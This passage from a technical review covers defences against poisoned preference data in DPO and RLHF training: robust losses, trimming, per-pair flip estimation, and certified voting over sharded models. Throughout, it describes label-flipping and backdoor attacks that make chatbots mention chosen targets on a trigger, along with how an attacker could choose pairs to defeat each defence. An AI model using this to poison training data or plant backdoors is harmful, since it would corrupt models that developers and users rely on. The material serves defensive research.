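At a 30% flip rate, the first factor is 2.5, so the same guarantee requires 6.25 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The error still goes to zero as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, but in practice they have to tune it.

Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, pays less attention to pairs that the model fits badly. If $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, it minimises

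$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

The setting $\beta'$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the loss rises. Since $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the observed label, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximising the average of $p_i^{1/\beta'}$. For $\beta' \ge 1$, Dr. DPO therefore has the same minimum as generalised cross-entropy with $q = 1/\beta'$. At $\beta'=1$ it amounts to mean absolute error, and a flipped pair has as large a gradient as an honest pair with the same responses, whereas under ordinary DPO its gradient is seven times as large at $z=2$. Like mean absolute error, Dr. DPO fails where flipped pairs outnumber similar honest ones.

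### When the attacker chooses the pairs

For log-linear policies, the constant gradient shift shows exactly how robust DPO fails. Flipping a set $A$ of pairs adds $\beta\sum_{i\in A} v_i$ to the total gradient, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Robust DPO's correction adds an amount that depends only on the observed labels. Combining the two leaves an error of

$$\frac{\beta}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big(\sum_{i\in A} v_i \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\Big).$$

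If the flips are random, the first sum is on average $\varepsilon$ times the second, and the error averages zero. An attacker can choose $A$ so that the first sum is far from $\varepsilon$ times the second, and the factor in front then magnifies the difference.

Suppose the two responses in each of 100 pairs differ in a single feature, by 0.1 in ninety pairs and by 1.9 in the other ten, for a total of 28. Ten random flips shift the gradient by $2.8\beta$ on average, and the correction removes that shift. If the attacker flips the ten large pairs, the shift is $19\beta$ under ordinary DPO and $(19-2.8)\beta/0.8 = 20.25\beta$ under robust DPO, so the correction increases the shift slightly even though the developer has the flip rate exactly right.

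### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate is unrealistic even for honest annotators, who make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own rate $\varepsilon_i$ and minimise

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big].$$

A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_i$ from how long the responses are, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the chatbot's training so far favours one of them. The method alternates between updating this model and updating the chatbot.

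If the estimated rate is 30% and the chatbot strongly disagrees with a label ($z=-2$), the pair's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12. At 50% the pair has no effect, and above that it trains the chatbot towards the opposite preference.

With 40% of the labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B trained with this loss ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the next best method and 47.7% for robust DPO. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, the new loss reached 98.8% and the best alternative 62.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 78.9% and 66.6%.

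But the flips were easy to predict, because Xu and colleagues created them with another logistic model, which used the same kinds of features and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold. They did make the task harder for their own method by giving it only the lengths. The method might learn the pattern left by an attacker who picks pairs by length difference, as RankPoison does, though they did not test that. There would be no such pattern to learn if the attacker picked pairs with nothing unusual about these features.

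Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's responses. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a model trained with ordinary DPO ranked only 51.9% of pairs correctly, close to chance, but a language-model judge still chose its responses over the starting model's about 64% of the time.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

The Trim-K method of Yang and colleagues scores every pair by the length of its gradient shift, $s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$, and removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. $K$ should be at least the number of flipped labels. The method isn't designed to find those labels, and flipping a label doesn't change its pair's score.

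Two errors remain. The removed pairs were mostly or partly honest, so training without them changes the result even if nobody attacked, and some flipped pairs may survive. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the sorted scores and $\delta = s_{(K+1)}$ the highest score left. Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient differs from the one on the full clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}\Big)}_{\text{lost clean data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}.$$

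If the loss curves enough in every direction that training uses, this also limits how far the trained policy can drift, however long training runs.

The bound doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\frac1N\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}$, which is already part of the first term. In the example with 100 pairs and $\beta=1$, the undefended limit is 0.19 and the bound for trimming is 0.21. The argument for trimming is that losing the removed data usually changes the gradient by less than the bound allows. At the start of training, removing the ten large pairs changes the clean gradient by 0.09, and surviving flips can add at most 0.011.

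Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but reduces the weight of the top $K$. The pair ranked $r$ among these gets weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, so the method approaches full removal when $\tau$ is small and ordinary DPO when $\tau$ is large.

Yang and colleagues tested both on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was log-linear, built on fixed features from a small text encoder, so no language model generated any text. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where lower is better. The "penalty" is for moving the parameters away from those of the reference policy. WDPO is a loss designed for cases where later use differs from the training data.

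| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
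| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from an attack that suits it perfectly. The attacker flipped exactly the 48,000 pairs that the method removes, so the remaining 0.018 is just the cost of losing them. Trimming the same number from clean data also costs 0.018. (The zeros in the first column assume the developer knows there is no attack and sets $K$ to zero.)

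The targeted attack is the greedy one from the same group's earlier work. Only 42% of its flips were among the top 48,000 pairs, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, reducing divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118. WDPO did slightly better still, but its divergence is about 0.1 in every column, including the one without an attack, so it resists the attacker partly because it learns a different policy from ordinary DPO even on clean data.

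Robust DPO had the lowest divergence under random flips but the highest under the targeted attack, where its divergence was almost four times that of ordinary DPO even though it used the true flip rate. Dr. DPO did nearly as badly under the targeted attack, because it treats honest pairs as noise once the model starts to fit the flipped labels they contradict.

### Smaller attacks

Poisoning 30% of a preference dataset would take a very large group of annotators. Yang and colleagues call this rate a stress test, and they also tried smaller targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. This table compares the divergence for DPO and for Trim-K with the penalty. Its figures are not comparable with those above because they cover only two responses per prompt.

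| Dataset | 5% flipped: DPO | 5%: Trim-K with penalty | 30% flipped: DPO | 30%: Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the data poisoned, the defended policy ended up further from the clean policy than the undefended one did. This is the more relevant case, since most attacks on language models in the previous section used 5% or less. The result doesn't justify ignoring small attacks, because divergence measures the total change in the policy, and a backdoor can be dangerous while changing very little on ordinary prompts.

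Choosing $K$ is also hard. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and picked $K$ by comparing policies with the clean policy on held-out prompts, which a real developer couldn't do. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was not to trim.

### A comparison on a language model

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared robust losses on Llama-3.2-1B. Their method, TPO, guards against changes in the mix of users, the prompts and the preferences. For the poisoning tests they used only the last part, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the model agrees with the label:

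$$L(w,l) + \rho\,\max(z, 0).$$

The TPO loss is very close to the cDPO loss, which equals $L(w,l)+\varepsilon z$ because $L(l,w) = L(w,l) + z$. With $\rho=\varepsilon$, the two losses are identical when $z$ is positive, and they have the same minimum for rates below one half. When $z$ is negative, TPO reduces to ordinary DPO.

The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of the preference labels in a dataset of short emotional texts. They chose which pairs to flip either at random or by the largest gap in a reward model's scores, then tested how well each trained model ranked clean pairs. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose. Robust DPO did best against random flips. Against flips of the pairs with the largest gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones.

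That agrees with the log-linear experiments about what robust DPO is good for. It is weaker evidence for TPO, since the poisoning comparison did not include cDPO. Jian and Yang also capped the flip rate that robust DPO could assume at 20%, although they flipped up to 40% of the labels. They tuned all the methods on clean validation labels, which someone with a poisoned dataset may not have.

### RLHF with a corrupted share of pairs

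Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for RLHF against the stronger of the two theoretical adversaries, who can rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, responses as well as labels. (The paper calls this Huber's model, which is the weaker one.)

The basic method fits a reward model using only the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of preference pairs that a single model can fit best, much as TRIM does for regression. It then uses an algorithm for learning from corrupted data to find a policy for that reward.

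This works better when the pairs cover the space of feature differences well. If only a few pairs show a particular difference, such as in how politely the two responses refuse a request, the adversary can rewrite all of them. The strongest guarantee therefore requires the pairs to vary in every direction by at least $5\varepsilon$ in the paper's units. The policy's expected reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

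Real preference data probably don't cover every direction that well. A weaker condition requires coverage only of the directions that matter for comparing a good target policy with the policies that produced the data. Under this condition, Mandal and colleagues use a cautious version of RLHF, like the one Zhou and colleagues analysed, that judges each policy by its worst plausible reward. The bound on the loss grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under an additional coverage condition and a different algorithm. Ignoring constants, the bounds at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ are 0.32 and 0.1, compared with about 0.01 under full coverage.

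The proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer knows a limit on $\varepsilon$. The researchers tested the approach only in grid-world simulations and left an experiment on fine-tuning a language model to future work.

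## Certificates for generated text and preference training

The certificates described so far cover a classifier that picks one class from a short list. A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), models trained on separate shards vote on each prediction. These models would rarely write the same answer, so they cannot usefully vote on whole answers. They can vote on one token at a time, but each vote depends on the tokens before it. If an attacker changes the first token, the certificates for the later ones no longer apply, because they were calculated for different preceding text.

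### Stability and validity

In February 2026, researchers extended DPA to generated text with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). It distinguishes two guarantees.

Let $F_D(s)$ be the token that the models trained on dataset $D$ choose after the text $s$. Suppose they answer the prompt $x$ with the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$. The answer is stable against $k$ changes if, for every dataset $D'$ within $k$ changes of $D$,

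$$F_{D'}(x\,a_1\cdots a_{i-1}) = a_i \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,L.$$

If the first token cannot change, the vote on the second token follows the same text as before, and so on for later tokens. The certificate for the whole answer is therefore the smallest of the $L$ certificates for its tokens.

Stability is stricter than most developers need. An answer that starts with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless. Validity only rules out a particular harmful text $t_1, \dots, t_T$:

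$$F_{D'}(x\,t_1\cdots t_{i-1}) \ne t_i.$$

The TPA paper requires this at every position it certifies, even if the model has already written the harmful text up to that point. The requirement is cautious, because an attacker has to win every vote to produce the whole text, so one token that the attacker can't force would prevent it. But unlike stability, validity doesn't rule out a paraphrase of the harmful text.

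### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Suppose 20 shards cast 12, 5 and 3 votes for three possible next tokens, and the third is harmful. Moving four votes from the first token to the second is enough to change the winner, because the second then leads 9 to 8. Making the harmful token win takes five moved votes, because it would still trail the first token 7 to 8 after four and would lead 8 to 7 after five.

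In general, let the harmful token $t$ start with $v_t$ votes and every other token $c$ with $V_c$. After $k$ changes in its favour, $t$ has $v_t + k$ votes, so every other token must have at most $v_t + k - 1$. The attacker can manage this only if

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\big(0,\; V_c - (v_t + k - 1)\big) \;\le\; k.$$

The smallest such $k$ is the number of changes the attacker needs to win outright. The difference from stability is largest when the models are split between two harmless tokens. With votes of 9, 9 and 2, one change can alter the winner, but the third token needs six changes to win.

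The calculation assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a shard's model. For preference data, the developer should assign pairs to shards by a rule that ignores which response is preferred, so that flipping a label affects only one shard.

### Tokens, phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must wait for each result before continuing. The TPA paper therefore also lets each model write a phrase of several tokens and vote for it as a whole.

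The drawback of voting on whole phrases is that the votes are split among more options. Suppose 18 of 20 models agree on each token of a five-token phrase, and their disagreements are independent. The 18 to 2 vote on a single token has the same winner even after seven changed votes. Only about 12 models will agree on all five tokens, so if the runner-up phrase gets two votes, the result is stable against only four changed votes.

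In the paper's tests, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. The researchers explain that the models tended to settle into the same standard refusal, especially when each had little training data. This agreement produces a strong certificate, but it may also mean that the models refuse too often.

The third type of certificate covers several prompts at once. For example, if a user asks "Are you sure?" after a harmful answer, the attacker has to win the votes on both answers with the same poisoned dataset. The developer can calculate how many prompts in a batch one attack can affect, as with the collective guarantees for classifiers.

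### Certified DPO

To test these methods on preference training, the researchers split HH-RLHF into 20 shards and used DPO to train a separate copy of each of three small language models on every shard. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a stable first token and the average number of tokens certified as stable from the start of the answer. In a run-off, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

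| Model | Rule | First token, $k=1$ | First token, $k=9$ | Length, $k=1$ | Length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | DPA | 94.6 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | DPA with run-off | 100.0 | 62.0 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B | DPA, collective | 95.1 | 46.3 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 86.3 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA with run-off | 100.0 | 42.4 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA, collective | 88.4 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
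| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 91.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA with run-off | 100.0 | 53.9 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA, collective | 93.0 | 22.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The first token matters because it often determines whether a chatbot refuses. But even against a single change, no rule certified more than about eight tokens on average, which is shorter than a typical sentence.

The run-off figures at $k=9$ are hard to explain. If one of the 20 models puts a different token first, an attacker can switch nine others to that token and force a 10-to-10 tie. Apart from ties, both rules therefore need all 20 models to agree, so a run-off should make no difference. Ties can't account for the gap, because DPA without a run-off certifies every 19-to-1 vote at $k=7$, yet it certified only 26.8% of Gemma's first tokens there. The two rules may have used different votes, for example if the models sampled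 tokens at random under one rule and compared scores under the other.

For validity, the researchers took the potentially unsafe response in each HH-RLHF pair as the text to rule out.

| Model | Rule | First token, $k=1$ | First token, $k=9$ | Length, $k=1$ | Length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | TPA | 100.0 | 54.8 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-1B | TPA, collective | 100.0 | 99.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
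| Gemma2-2B | TPA | 100.0 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | TPA, collective | 100.0 | 95.5 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | TPA | 100.0 | 38.6 | 25.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | TPA, collective | 100.0 | 92.6 | 26.6 | 21.2 |

Ruling out one text is clearly easier than guaranteeing that the whole answer stays the same. The collective figures, however, look too good. At $k=7$, 34% of Gemma's prompts had no individual certificate. If the individual calculation is exact, as the paper says, no token had more than about 13 votes on those prompts. An attacker who controls any nine shards has nine votes for the harmful token, while a token with 13 votes keeps only about seven on average. One attack on nine shards should succeed on most of that 34% at once, leaving roughly 70% of prompts safe instead of 95.5%.

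The optimisation problem printed in the paper also lets the attacker change only shards that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the proof describes. That may be a misprint. A collective guarantee doesn't identify which prompts are safe, so a developer worried about a particular prompt needs the individual figures.

### Nine changes against thousands of poisoned pairs

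Twenty shards can't certify stability beyond $k=9$, because changing ten votes would tie even a unanimous result. Known attacks use far more poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of 42,537 pairs, or more than 2,100, to backdoor a chatbot. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, or about 4,800. Even the small dataset in the DPO test from *LLM Hypnosis* contained 200 poisoned pairs.

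More shards would raise the limit. To certify against a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of $N$ pairs, the developer needs more than $2\varepsilon N$ shards, which leaves fewer than

$$\frac{N}{2\varepsilon N} = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

pairs in each. That is 100 pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and only ten at 5%, however large the dataset. Even then, the vote would have to be almost unanimous.

A stable answer can also be a poor one. Twenty copies of the starting model would agree on every token despite having learned nothing from the preference data. Each shard's model trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model trained on the full dataset, so the models may agree partly because they had changed so little.

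The certificates also cover only the preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning and preference training can each draw on untrusted sources. All 20 models start from the same checkpoint, so poison in that checkpoint could affect every vote. To certify both stages, a developer would have to split the fine-tuning data as well.

### Choosing a tool

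The strongest certificates in the TPA paper are for a much simpler task, in which an agent chooses one of 150 software tools. The researchers divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each by supervised fine-tuning. They counted every tool other than the predicted one as harmful, so validity is much the same as stability.

The median certified radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data. This is close to the maximum for 500 shards, so on at least half of the test prompts nearly all the models chose the same tool. The ensemble was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

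Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but still take 500 times the computation. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, answers were up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

These results don't show that supervised fine-tuning is more stable than DPO, because the two experiments used different models, data and numbers of shards. The tasks also differed, and a request often has one obvious tool but many acceptable first words for a reply. A fair test would use both methods to train the same model on the same prompts and shards.

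If anything, supervised fine-tuning was more vulnerable than DPO to the attacks by Wu et al. and Fu et al. This is consistent with the tool-calling result, because a certificate depends on how much the models agree, and models that agree on clean data may still learn a backdoor easily.

### Testing the vote against a real attack

The researchers also tested the 20-shard DPO ensembles against Fu and colleagues' attack, which makes a model mention a chosen company, politician or topic when a trigger appears. They poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. In the worst case for a single model, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 48.9 percentage points. The ensemble reduced this to 5.7 points, the largest increase for the ensemble in any of the 24 comparisons.

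This is encouraging, but the test doesn't separate the effect of voting from the effect of shorter training. Each shard had the same 10% poisoning rate as the full dataset, but its model trained for a twentieth as many steps and so trained on far fewer poisoned pairs. Testing one shard's model on its own would show how much the vote adds.

Voting token by token may also suppress the attack because the poisoned models mention the company at different points in their answers, so its name rarely wins a majority at any one point. The attack in this test was not designed to beat a vote, and an attacker who knew about the ensemble could always put the name in the same place, such as the first sentence.

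### Bounding the whole policy

Another approach is to limit how far an attacker can move the trained policy, which needs only one model. For DPO with a log-linear policy, Yang and colleagues prove that the parameters trained on poisoned data with Trim-K stay within

$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu}$$

of those trained on clean data without it. Here $\Delta$ is their bound on the error in the gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves in its flattest direction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of this distance. The guarantee requires training to stay within a bounded region.

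The bound can be too loose to use. With 100 features, feature differences of length 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and flips on 1% of the pairs, $\Delta$ is about 0.003. The curvature $\mu$ is at most $\beta^2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac1{100} = 0.000025$, so the distance limit is at least 120. That would allow the log-odds between two responses to change by 120, enough to reverse any preference. A penalty on moving away from the reference policy increases the curvature and tightens the limit, but it also changes what the model learns from clean data.

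### Attackers who adapt during training

Both approaches assume that the attacker finishes poisoning the dataset before training starts. Bose and colleagues instead certify the long-run average loss against an online attacker, who watches the model and supplies each new data point with probability $\varepsilon$.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the model has parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the next update. The developer chooses any bounded function $\lambda(\theta)$ and calculates

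$$B = \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's data point. At every step, the damage plus the expected change in $\lambda$ is at most $B$. Over many steps, the changes in $\lambda$ add up to just its final value minus its first, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps. The average damage is therefore at most $B$, whatever the attacker does in response to the model.

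The earlier example of a learner that estimates an average shows how this works. The true value and all honest points are 0, and the filter accepts points within $r$ of the current estimate $\theta$. Let the damage be $\theta$ itself and the step size $\eta$. Since the attacker's point can be at most $\theta + r$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'] \le \theta + \eta\big(\varepsilon r - (1-\varepsilon)\theta\big).$$

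Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/(\eta(1-\varepsilon))$ cancels the terms in $\theta$ and leaves $B = \varepsilon r/(1-\varepsilon)$. With 30% poison, this is $0.43r$, which matches what the adaptive attacker achieved in that example.

Finding a good $\lambda$ is much harder for larger models. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions and can compute the bound for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also use the bound to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Because a developer won't have the clean data in advance, they use similar datasets instead.

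The test on human feedback uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A fixed language model, BERT, turns each prompt and response into a list of features, which the researchers reduce to 30 dimensions. The reward model is a linear function of those features. The certified loss was much lower with well-chosen settings than with poor ones.

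A linear reward model could fairly easily be trained on preference pairs instead of ratings, using the difference between two responses' features as its input. The bigger gap is that developers usually train a reward model with billions of parameters and then use it to train a chatbot. The certificate covers neither the features such a model learns nor the reinforcement learning that follows. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.
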